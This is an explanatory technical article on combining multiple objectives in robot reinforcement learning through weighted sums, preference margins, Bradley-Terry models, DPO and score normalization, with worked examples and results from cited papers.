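# Combining multiple objectives through weighted preference margins in robot reinforcement learning

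## Rewards, preferences and the weighted margin

A weighted preference margin is a single number that compares two attempts by a robot at the same task on several criteria. An engineer scores each attempt on every criterion, such as success, speed and contact force, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the products, and subtracts one attempt's total from the other's. The sign of the difference determines which attempt training favours. Researchers use the technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score, to train both robot arms that handle objects and robots that walk.

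### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. For a robot arm, the policy might be a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands many times a second. One attempt at the task produces a trajectory, the record of observations and actions. Each step earns a reward, a number for how good that step was, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. In many formulations, a discount factor slightly below one makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return.

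The return is a single number because training requires an ordering of policies, and with single numbers any two policies either tie or one ranks higher. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards that are instead lists with one entry per criterion. Such lists order policies only partially, because one policy can be faster but less safe than another. To rank those two, someone has to choose a function that turns the list into a single value, and that function contains a judgment about which criteria matter more.

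Human judges face the same problem. When one trajectory is faster and another is safer, it is unclear which a person should prefer overall, as Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. A judge who answers anyway has applied some trade-off between speed and safety, but the recorded answer doesn't show which.

The simplest function that does the job is the weighted sum, which papers call linear scalarization. For a trajectory A with scores r_1(A) to r_n(A) on n criteria, it is

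S(A) = w_1 r_1(A) + w_2 r_2(A) + … + w_n r_n(A)

where each w_i is a fixed number, the weight of criterion i. It is convenient to define every score so that higher is better, which means that seconds and collisions enter with a minus sign. Each weight then gives the amount that one unit of its criterion adds to the total. Hayes and colleagues require the weights to be positive and to sum to one. Working robot code often ignores that convention. *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trains robots to move about while handling objects, adds up eleven terms. A staged task reward has weight +10, a penalty for contact forces above 6,000 newtons has weight −10, and a penalty on squared joint torques has weight −0.0005. The minus signs do the work that negated scores do in the formula above.

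Some rewards are weighted sums even though they list no weights. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its reward is −1 for every step before the last. The reward for the last step is 0 if the robot succeeded and a large negative constant, −C_fail, if it failed. The return therefore combines speed and success at a fixed rate, since a failure lowers the return as much as C_fail extra steps would. The developers choose C_fail to be large enough that failed attempts always have low values, and in doing so they decide how much time a success is worth.

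### From the sum to the margin

The weighted margin between trajectories A and B is the weighted sum for A minus the weighted sum for B. Grouping the terms by criterion gives

M(A, B) = S(A) − S(B) = w_1 [r_1(A) − r_1(B)] + … + w_n [r_n(A) − r_n(B)]

If M(A, B) is positive, the weights favour A; if it is negative, they favour B. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) models a person's choices with the same expression, so that the person prefers A exactly when the weighted difference in features is above zero. The weights are unknown there, and the robot infers them from the person's answers, but the algebra is the same when an engineer picks the weights by hand.

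Applying the weights at every step also gives the same result as applying them once at the end. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, uses a weighted sum of features as the reward at each step. Adding those rewards along the trajectory gives the same total as adding up each feature first and then applying the weights. A designer can therefore think in whole-trajectory quantities, such as total seconds and number of collisions, even if the training code computes rewards step by step.

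An objective on which two trajectories score equally contributes nothing to the margin. If both attempts succeed, the success terms cancel, and the comparison depends only on speed and gentleness, however large the weight on success.

Suppose a robot arm places a cup on a shelf. Trajectory A takes 10 seconds and includes one hard contact, a knock against the shelf. Trajectory B takes 14 seconds and has no hard contact. Score time as minus the number of seconds and contact as minus the number of hard contacts, and call the weights w_time and w_contact. Then

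M(A, B) = w_time (−10 + 14) + w_contact (−1 − 0) = 4 w_time − w_contact

With w_time = 1 and w_contact = 3, the weighted sums are −13 for A and −14 for B. The margin is +1, so training favours A, the fast attempt with the hard contact. Raising w_contact to 6 lowers A's sum to −16 and leaves B's at −14. The margin becomes −2, so training favours B, the slow, clean attempt. The two attempts tie when w_contact is four times w_time, which means that avoiding one hard contact is worth four seconds.

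The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate between the criteria. At the first setting, a contact counts as much as three seconds, and at the second, as much as six. The preference between A and B flips at four seconds per contact, but that threshold is specific to this pair of trajectories. If B had taken 20 seconds, the threshold would have been ten, and both settings would have favoured A. An engineer who sets the exchange rate after looking at one pair therefore also determines the preference in many pairs they haven't looked at.

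A single total hides the differences on each criterion. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot ran into a vase. Being told only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451 is less useful than being told that it would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. Writing the margin criterion by criterion keeps that information. In the cup example, the margin is four seconds gained and one contact suffered, and a person can disagree with the weights without disputing the measurements.

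### The Pareto front

Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weights. Suppose a third attempt, C, lasts 15 seconds and has one hard contact. A is faster than C and has the same number of hard contacts, so A beats C at any positive weights. B also beats C, because it is faster and has fewer hard contacts. Hayes and colleagues define this relation, called Pareto dominance, for policies and their expected returns. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Improving on one of these policies in one criterion means doing worse in another.

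If A and B stood for the average behaviour of two policies, and the only other policy available behaved like C, the front would consist of A and B. Measurements of time and contacts alone could not determine which of the two is better, so the weights are used to choose between them. With strictly positive weights, the policy with the highest weighted sum always lies on the front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But not every policy on the front can be selected this way, because linear weights cannot select policies where the front bends inward. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes this limitation and describes linear weights as ubiquitous in the field.

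### From a margin to a probability

So far a margin of 0.01 and a margin of 100 have had the same consequence, since only the sign counted. People are less consistent than that. They disagree about close cases and mostly agree about lopsided ones. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, captures this by making the chance of a preference depend on the difference in scores:

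P(A preferred to B) = exp S(A) / [exp S(A) + exp S(B)] = σ(S(A) − S(B))

Here exp is the exponential function and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. When S is a weighted sum, the quantity inside σ is the weighted margin. Only the difference between the two trajectories' scores matters, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change the value of σ.

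In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the model to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, and each clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. The researchers compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. They use no discount factor in the sum, which amounts to assuming that the judge does not care when in the clip something happens.

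The following table shows the numbers for the cup example. The last two rows have the same exchange rates as the first two, but their weights are scaled down to sum to one.

| w_time | w_contact | S(A) | S(B) | Margin M(A, B) | Chance that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −13 | −14 | +1 | 73% |
| 1 | 6 | −16 | −14 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −3.25 | −3.5 | +0.25 | 56% |
| 0.14 | 0.86 | −2.29 | −2 | −0.29 | 43% |

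Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the favoured trajectory unchanged in each case but moves the probabilities towards one half. The ratio of the weights therefore sets the trade-off, while their overall size sets how decisive the judge is assumed to be. The overall size matters when the margin goes into a Bradley–Terry formula, but not when an engineer only wants to know which trajectory has the higher score.

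The model is also known to underestimate mistakes when the margin is large. Its predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the margin grows, but real people occasionally press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%, and the first two rows of the table become 71% and 16%.

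In most uses of the formula, the comparisons are known and the task is to find scores that explain them. A reward model is a network trained to produce such scores, usually by minimizing −log σ(score of the preferred trajectory minus score of the rejected one), averaged over all the pairs. A policy can then train on those scores by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Direct preference optimization

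Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for language models, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, rewrote it for whole robot trajectories. The training data are pairs of trajectories that begin from the same state, with one marked as preferred (τ⁺) and the other as rejected (τ⁻). The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

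L = −E [ log σ( β log [π(τ⁺) / π_ref(τ⁺)] − β log [π(τ⁻) / π_ref(τ⁻)] ) ]

E is the average over all pairs. π(τ) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to the actions in trajectory τ, and π_ref(τ) is the same probability under a frozen reference policy, normally the policy at the start of training. For a robot, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over steps, where each term is the log ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the action recorded at that step. β is a positive constant that controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference.

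The formula follows from choosing the policy that maximizes the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. The best policy takes the reference probability of each trajectory, multiplies it by exp(S(τ)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives S(τ) = β log [π(τ)/π_ref(τ)] plus a constant that comes from the rescaling. The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for both trajectories in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in scores, so the constant cancels, leaving the DPO loss, in which the policy itself serves as the reward model.

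At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 50% for every pair. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the implied preference rises to 80%. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 53%, so the policy would have to move much further from the reference to fit the same label.

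A DPO label records which trajectory is better but not by how much. In the cup example, a contact weight of 6 gives a margin of −2, and a contact weight of 60 gives a margin of −56. Both weights produce the same training pair, with B preferred and A rejected, and therefore the same loss. The weights still fix the trade-off, because they determine the label of every pair. In *MO-VLA*, Yang, Wu and Jing (2026) criticize robot models fine-tuned on such pairs because the learned policy contains a preset ratio of, for instance, smoothness to speed, which a user cannot change afterwards.

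### Other meanings of "margin"

The literature uses "margin" loosely, but in "weighted margin" it means a difference between two scores. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses it in this sense when it calls the expression inside σ in the DPO loss the "implicit margin". That expression is the difference between the scores that the policy implies.

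Other papers use "margin" to mean the minimum required difference in scores. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number inside σ, which they call an offset. The preferred response must then score higher than the rejected one by at least that much. Setting the offset to zero restores ordinary DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls this kind of number a target margin. "Offset" is clearer because it distinguishes the requirement from the actual difference in scores.

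A robot's safety margin is a physical distance. Unlike a weighted preference margin, it doesn't compare two trajectories or involve weights. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars and added a penalty for coming close to them. The smallest clearance rose from 9.6 to 47.9 millimetres, and the path became about 19% longer. Clearance could well be one of the criteria in a weighted sum, where it would compete with speed because it lengthens the path.

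### Where the weights enter

An engineer can apply a chosen set of weights at different points in training, most directly in the reward. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) learn separate scores for a four-legged robot's velocity tracking, stability and smoothness, then add them with weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat ground. The policy trains on this weighted sum, so the size of every difference in the scores affects training.

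The weights can instead be used to rank trajectories. Zhang and colleagues give each recorded robot trajectory a weighted score and sort the trajectories for each task. They then pair the best with the worst to make training data for DPO, so the policy learns only from their order.

The remaining place to combine the objectives is the loss. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for language models that takes the preference labels from one criterion and inserts the weighted score difference on the remaining criteria into the DPO loss as an offset. Both the size and the sign of that difference therefore affect the policy.

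## Scoring each criterion and putting the scores on one scale

In the cup example, both criteria were easy to express as numbers, one in seconds and the other as a count of hard contacts. For qualities such as gentleness or smoothness, an engineer first has to choose a formula. The formula determines how large the scores are, so it affects the trade-off as much as the weight does.

### From behaviour to numbers

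The simplest score is an indicator, which is 1 if something happened and 0 if it didn't. Indicators suit success, collisions and joints that move past their limits. But summing a collision indicator over a trajectory gives the number of time steps spent in contact, not the number of collisions. At 50 steps per second, a robot that leans on a shelf for one second receives 50 penalties. Counting separate contacts requires a rule for when a contact begins. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates robot arms that scratch, wash and feed a person. Its penalty for repeated touching applies only when the contact force rises from below 0.1 newtons to 0.1 or more between consecutive steps.

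Engineers usually score effort and roughness by squaring them. The score for torque, the turning force at a joint, is the sum of the squared torques over all joints, written ‖τ‖². Doubling every torque quadruples this score, so short bursts of effort add more to it than the same effort spread out. For smoothness, *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the squared change in the robot's commands from one step to the next, and also the squared change in that change. An engineer can score jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by squaring the difference between the accelerations at neighbouring steps.

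Two formulas for the same criterion can reward different behaviour. Chen and colleagues list a fixed penalty for any joint beyond its limit, so halving the distance past the limit doesn't reduce it. Huang and colleagues make the penalty proportional to that distance.

A sponge is useless if it barely touches the skin and unpleasant if it presses too hard, so contact force needs a preferred range. In *Assistax*, a force inside this range scores 1. Outside it, the score is exp(−(f − c)²/(2w²)), where f is the force, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. The default range is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, so a force of 4.5 newtons scores 0.14. The score drops abruptly from 1 to 0.61 at the edge of the range, so two attempts whose forces differ by a hundredth of a newton can differ by 0.39 in score.

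### The expert quadruped reward

Chen and colleagues, who learn their own scores from comparisons, use a hand-designed reward as a baseline for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It adds up ten terms at every step:

| Criterion | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the commanded horizontal velocity | exp(−squared error / 0.25) | 1.0 |
| Tracking the commanded turning speed | exp(−squared error / 0.25) | 0.5 |
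| Time the feet spend in the air | Seconds, summed over feet | 1.0 |
| Vertical velocity | Square | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch velocity | Sum of squares | −0.05 |
| Joint torques | Sum of squares | −0.00001 |
| Joint accelerations | Sum of squares | −0.00000025 |
| Change in action | Sum of squares | −0.01 |
| Thigh or calf collision | 1 if it happens | −1.0 |
| Joint-limit violation | 1 if it happens | −10 |

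Scores for joint-limit violations and joint accelerations differ enormously in size, so the ratio of their weights doesn't measure how much more the designer cares about one than the other. The weight on joint-limit violations is 40 million times the weight on joint accelerations, but a violation scores only 1. If each of the robot's 12 joints accelerates at 100 radians per second squared, the acceleration score is 120,000, which the weight turns into a penalty of 0.03.

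The weights also depend on the units. Measuring the same accelerations in degrees would multiply the score by about 3,300, so the designer would have to divide the weight by the same factor to keep the reward unchanged.

Published weights can differ widely even for the same robot. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which also trains the Go2, uses the same weight on joint accelerations but a torque weight of −0.0002, 20 times as large. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid, the same paper uses an ankle torque weight of −0.00000015. An engineer who copies a weight from one robot to another may therefore get a very different trade-off.

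### Effective weight

Equal scores cancel in the margin, so a criterion's actual influence, or effective weight, depends on how much its score varies. A simple measure of it is the absolute value of the weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the score across the trajectories being compared. The next table applies this measure to five of the terms above. The weights are real, but the scores and standard deviations are invented, with magnitudes plausible for this kind of robot.

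| Criterion | Weight | Average score per step | Standard deviation between trajectories | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity tracking | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vertical velocity | −2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Joint accelerations | −0.00000025 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 0.02 |
| Joint-limit violation | −10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Joint torques | −0.00001 | 1,200 | 400 | 0.004 |

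With these numbers, joint accelerations have twice the influence of joint limits, despite having the smallest weight in the table. Vertical velocity has the largest weight among the terms that vary continuously, but only a fifth of the influence of velocity tracking.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a formula for this influence. If the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one weighted score and the total equals the standard deviation of that weighted score divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two equally weighted scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the score that varies less has little effect on training. If the scores are correlated, the formula has another term, because a criterion gains influence when its score rises and falls with the others. The researchers saw this effect in machine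 translation when they trained language models on accuracy and on how easy their Japanese was to read. The readability score varied more, and one model reached 0.99 on it by answering in English.

A term's effective weight describes only the trajectories used to compute it. If the robot never reaches its joint limits in those trajectories, the joint-limit term has an effective weight of zero, but it still deters the robot from reaching them, since one step of violation would cancel ten steps of perfect velocity tracking.

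A higher total reward doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. In the quadruped experiments of *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), the total rose from about 116 to 155 between two groups of runs, after the weights on velocity tracking increased from 5.0 and 2.5 to 7.0 and 3.5. The tracking score divided by its weight stayed at about 0.88, and the velocity error rose slightly from 0.29 to 0.32.

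### Common scales

The most direct remedy is to divide each score by a typical or maximum value. *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross rough terrain, divides each joint's velocity by the maximum for that joint, squares the results and averages them over the joints. Its weights are −0.96 for joint velocity and 1.0 for velocity tracking, and a reader can compare them, unlike the weights in the quadruped table.

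Averaging also removes accidental differences in scale. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) averages its joint and foot terms because its simulated robots have different numbers of joints and feet. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) averages squared torque over the simulation steps within each control step, so that changing the control frequency doesn't change the balance between the terms.

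Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't give the criteria equal influence. A generous time limit, for example, makes speed count for little. If the limit is 60 seconds and every attempt takes between 10 and 14 seconds, the divided scores differ by at most 0.07.

Standardizing instead uses the spread observed in a set of trajectories. The engineer computes the mean and standard deviation of each score, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In a margin, the means cancel, so only the division matters. Every criterion now has a standard deviation of 1, and its weight equals its effective weight on that dataset. The method is sensitive to outliers. A few violent crashes can inflate the standard deviation of joint acceleration so much that the differences between ordinary attempts almost disappear. Dividing by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles is less sensitive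 to outliers.

Another option is to give every criterion the same kind of score. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), Munn, Tidd and colleagues added criteria such as hip height and energy use to a humanoid running task. To try to weight the criteria equally, they gave the robot a fixed bonus whenever its behaviour fell inside a chosen range. They still had to multiply the stride-length bonus by 250 and the others by 5, because the stride-length bonus also depended on how long the foot stayed on the ground.

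### A fixed share of the reward

An engineer may care more about how much all the preferences together can count against the task than about the scale of each one. Hinckeldey and colleagues therefore give the preference terms a fixed budget, which they describe as 40 to 50% of the maximum attainable per-step reward. Each simulated person has a preferred range of force, a preferred range of speed, a dislike of repeated contacts, and a weight for each. The researchers divide the budget among the terms in proportion to these weights.

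The detailed formula differs a little from that description. It divides the budget B among speed, force and a third term called action efficiency:

share of term i = B × w_i / (w_speed + w_force + w_action)

If the weights are 2, 1 and 1, speed can contribute up to half of the positive budget B, and the other two terms up to a quarter each. Doubling all three weights leaves these shares unchanged. The contact penalty is subtracted separately, so it can lower the preference reward but has no share of B.

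The percentage also refers to the combined maximum return for some tasks and to the task maximum alone for others. For scratching and bed bathing, the preference terms double the maximum return (from 1,000 to 2,000 for scratching), so they make up 50% of the combined maximum. For feeding, tooth brushing and arm assistance, they add 40% of the task maximum, which is about 29% of the combined maximum.

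A budget limits how much reward the preferences can provide, but it doesn't fix their effective weight. If every attempt stays inside the preferred ranges, the speed and force terms cancel in the margin. Preferences can also conflict with the task. The scratching reward is highest near 3 newtons, but some simulated people's preferred range could end at 2.

Adding the preference terms made no meaningful difference to normalized performance when the robot and the simulated person trained together. Performance fell when the researchers trained robots with only the five partners who cared most about speed and then tested them with 625 others. This happened almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to new preferences, even though they received those preferences as inputs. Training with more partners made the drop considerably smaller.

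### Weighting before or after normalizing

Many robot policies learn by policy gradients, a family of methods that make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference from expectation is called the advantage. Standard code normalizes advantages within each batch of data by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If an engineer adds up weighted rewards and then runs this code, the weighting happens before the normalization.

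The alternative is to normalize each criterion separately and then apply the weights. The two orders can rank the same attempts differently. To show this, we can add a fourth attempt, D, to attempts A, B and C from the cup example, keeping the weights at 1 for time and 3 for hard contacts. For simplicity, each attempt's advantage here is its score minus the group average.

| Attempt | Time | Hard contacts | Weighted, then normalized | Normalized, then weighted |
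|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 1 | +1.09 | −1.73 |
| B | 14 s | 0 | +0.78 | +3.25 |
| C | 15 s | 1 | −0.47 | −3.00 |
| D | 21 s | 0 | −1.41 | +1.48 |

Weighting first ranks A best and D worst, while normalizing first ranks D second and A third. The rankings differ because the standard deviation is 3.94 seconds for time but only 0.5 for contacts. Dividing each criterion by its standard deviation makes one contact count as much as about 24 seconds (3 × 3.94 / 0.5) instead of 3.

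Either order is valid, but the order changes what the weights mean. A weight applied before normalizing is the value of one second or one contact, while a weight applied afterward is the value of one standard deviation. On a fixed dataset, converting between the two is easy. Weights of 3.94 and 1.5, applied after normalizing, would restore the original ranking.

Normalizing the total score can also discard the size of the margin. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two answers from a language model, each scored on two pass-or-fail criteria. If one answer fails both criteria, the other gets a normalized advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one or both. Normalizing each criterion separately gives 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. They apply the weights after this step, but found that a model may still favour an easy criterion over a harder one with a larger weight.

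*APEX* (2026) discusses the order of normalizing and weighting for image generation. It uses the term "variance hijacking" for when a criterion with widely spread scores dominates training despite equal weights. To prevent this, it normalizes each criterion, applies the weights, and normalizes the total again. The last step scales everything equally, so it doesn't change the exchange rates between criteria. The resulting images scored 5.92 for aesthetics, against 5.51 with fixed weights, but their text was less accurate, at 0.83 against 0.88. *APEX* also adjusts its weights during training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

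Robot researchers have used both orders. Huang and colleagues sort their rewards into four groups and train a separate critic, a network that predicts future reward, for each. They normalize each group's advantages and then multiply them by 2.5 for the task, 1 for style, 0.1 for regularization (penalties on effort and rough motion) and 1 for behaviour after standing up. In simulation, the robot stood up in 94 to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the terrain, while a version with a single critic never succeeded. The two versions differed in the number of critics as well as the normalization. The problem of scale remains within the regularization group, where weights range from −100 to −0.00000025. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) likewise normalizes separate advantages for locomotion, manipulation and foot contacts before adding them.

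Munn and colleagues argue against normalizing each reward term separately because doing so would erase the terms' relative scale. They instead divide all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum, which preserves the trade-offs the designer set between terms. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues compared normalizing before summing with normalizing after summing on the same robot with everything else held fixed, so their results don't show which order works better.

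### Normalizing over changing data

During training, the policy improves and the data change with it. If the code recomputes each criterion's standard deviation on every batch, the exchange rate changes too, even though the weights in the configuration file stay the same. In the cup example, the exchange rate is

seconds per contact = (w_contact / w_time) × (σ_time / σ_contact)

where σ is the standard deviation. At the start, half the attempts include a hard contact, and one contact is worth about 24 seconds. Suppose the robot becomes more consistent, and the standard deviation of its times falls to 0.8 seconds. A contact is then worth only about 5 seconds. If instead the times stay as varied as before but only one attempt in a hundred includes a contact, the standard deviation for contacts falls to 0.1, and a contact is worth about two minutes. If a batch contains no contacts at all, the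 criterion has no effect on that update.

Separate normalization can also amplify noise in a criterion that the policy has nearly mastered. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this for language models with four answers and two criteria. On the nearly mastered criterion, the scores differ by a meaningless 0.05 in either direction, and normalizing turns those differences into 1.41. The real difference on the other criterion becomes 1.73, and the noise is then large enough to reverse the ranking of two answers.

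Dividing the whole reward by one changing number is safer, because it scales every criterion by the same factor. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) does this for each type of robot, using a running estimate of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. Large torque penalties widen that range and shrink the robot's entire reward, including the part for velocity tracking. The exchange rates between that robot's criteria stay the same, but its rewards count for less in the shared training.

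An engineer can also compute the standard deviations once, on a reference dataset, and freeze them. This keeps the exchange rates between criteria fixed, but the effective weights still change as the policy improves. For example, when nearly every attempt avoids hard contacts, few comparisons depend on them, and the attempts differ mostly in speed.

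## Learning a score for each criterion from comparisons

The expert reward for the Unitree Go2 needs a formula and a weight for each of its ten terms. Instead of writing the formulas, an engineer can train a network on comparisons. A judge picks the better of two trajectories on a single criterion, and the network learns scores that explain these choices. In *MAPL*, by Chen and colleagues, the judge is a language model, and a simulated Go2 learns to walk without a hand-designed reward. The engineer still chooses weights, but for three criteria instead of ten terms.

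### The training loop

Chen and colleagues collect trajectories from the current policy and sample pairs of them. They reduce each trajectory to a few evenly spaced states (six in the published prompts) and send a language model numerical measurements from those states, such as velocities and body height, rather than video. The language model is GPT-5-mini in most experiments.

Each criterion has its own prompt. For velocity, the language model checks how closely the robot followed its commands, and errors in horizontal velocity count three times as much as errors in turning speed. For stability, it looks for a body height close to 0.34 metres and little bouncing or rocking. For smoothness, it looks for small changes in the joint commands and few stumbles. The language model can also declare a tie.

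Each criterion therefore contains its own trade-offs. The velocity prompt specifies a three-to-one trade-off in English, and in the smoothness prompt a clear stumble counts for more than slightly rougher commands. The prompts also contain some expertise about the robot, such as its correct height and a preference for a trotting gait, although Chen and colleagues describe the criteria as free of domain-specific engineering.

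One request covers 20 pairs on one criterion, so labelling 500 pairs on three criteria takes 75 requests. The researchers repeat the requests and keep the majority answer for each pair.

The labels train a small transformer, a type of neural network, to give every state three scores. Most of its layers serve all three criteria, and a separate output layer, called a head, produces the score for each one. If f_i(s) is the score of state s on criterion i, the Bradley–Terry model gives

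P(A preferred to B on criterion i) = σ( sum of f_i over the states of A − sum of f_i over the states of B )

Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, as it does for any reward model. A weighted sum then combines the heads into a total score for each state:

F(s) = w_velocity f_velocity(s) + w_stability f_stability(s) + w_smoothness f_smoothness(s)

Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand. They use 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat and wavy ground, and raise the smoothness weight to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles to discourage stumbling.

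The policy trains on rewards computed from F, and the cycle repeats with new trajectories. The scoring network updates 100 times less often than the policy, which limits calls to the language model.

### Rewarding the change in score

The reward at each step is the change in the total score since the previous step:

reward at step t = F(s_t) − F(s_{t−1})

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed this reward for use with language models that make ranking mistakes. They ask a model to rank two consecutive states several times and train on all the answers. If the answers split evenly, training pushes the two states' scores together. The change in score is then close to zero, so an uncertain judgment produces almost no reward instead of a misleading one. In a simulated maze with two locked doors, rankings that were right only 60% of the time still led to nearly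 optimal policies with ten answers per pair.

This protection is weaker in *MAPL*. Its language model compares whole trajectories instead of consecutive states, and the majority vote gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous answer.

The effect of the reward on the return depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel:

[F(s_1) − F(s_0)] + [F(s_2) − F(s_1)] + … + [F(s_T) − F(s_{T−1})] = F(s_T) − F(s_0)

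Only the first and last states matter. A robot that staggers through the whole attempt and ends in a good state earns as much as one that walked well throughout. With a discount factor γ, the cancellation is incomplete, and collecting the terms for each state gives

return = −F(s_0) + (1 − γ) [F(s_1) + γF(s_2) + … + γ^(T−2) F(s_{T−1})] + γ^(T−1) F(s_T)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, because the policy doesn't affect the starting state. The middle term is the ordinary discounted sum of the scores, multiplied by 1 − γ. Chen and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so this factor is 0.01. The last term counts the final state as if the robot stayed in it forever. After 500 steps, the factor on this last term is below 0.01, so in long attempts the return is almost the same as it would be if the policy were trained on the scores themselves, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

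For example, suppose F starts at 0, F is 2 while the robot walks well and 0 otherwise, and each attempt lasts 100 steps.

| Attempt | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Walks well from the first step | 2 | 2.00 |
| Walks well only at the last step | 2 | 0.74 |
| Walks well for 49 steps, then badly | 0 | 0.78 |

Discounting reverses the order of the last two attempts, because it gives credit for the 49 good steps.

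The formula resembles potential-based shaping, an older technique for speeding up reinforcement learning. Shaping keeps the task reward and adds γΦ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}) at each step, where the potential Φ is a function of the state. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng and colleagues proved that this addition doesn't change which policies are optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policies stay the same because the added terms cancel along the trajectory and leave −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every policy. For only that term to remain, the potential must be bounded if the task never ends, or zero in the final states if it does.

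*MAPL* has no task reward to add the shaping to. If Chen and colleagues had used the exact shaping formula alone under these conditions, every policy would have had the same return, and the robot would have had nothing to learn. Their formula leaves out γ, and this makes learning possible. The reward splits into two parts:

F(s_t) − F(s_{t−1}) = (1 − γ) F(s_t) + [γF(s_t) − F(s_{t−1})]

The bracket is a true shaping term. The first part, the learned score divided by 100, acts as the task reward. The 1999 theorem therefore doesn't show that *MAPL* leads to the right behaviour, which depends on whether the learned score is a good objective. Bahrpeyma likewise restricts the theorem to rewards that an engineer adds to a task reward, and treats learned rewards that replace the task reward as a separate class.

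The split also suggests why the change in score might speed up training. For learners that store their value estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimates. Here, the learner would start by assuming that the robot's current score will last. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, so this is only a possible explanation.

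In experiments with five random seeds on each of four terrains, *MAPL* learned more slowly and ended with worse velocity tracking when the policy trained on the score directly. When Chen and colleagues applied the change in score to the rewards of two competing methods, training often became unstable or stopped improving early.

### Accuracy of the comparisons

To check the language model's answers, Chen and colleagues compared them with the expert reward on 100 pairs of trajectories.

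| Questions put to the language model | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall answer | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three separate answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, repeated requests | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Chen and colleagues check the overall answer, which is 63% accurate, against the full expert reward. They check each separate answer against only the part of that reward for its criterion. A language model could judge all three criteria correctly and still be marked wrong overall because it weights them differently from the expert. The table therefore doesn't show that separate questions raise accuracy from 63% to 88%.

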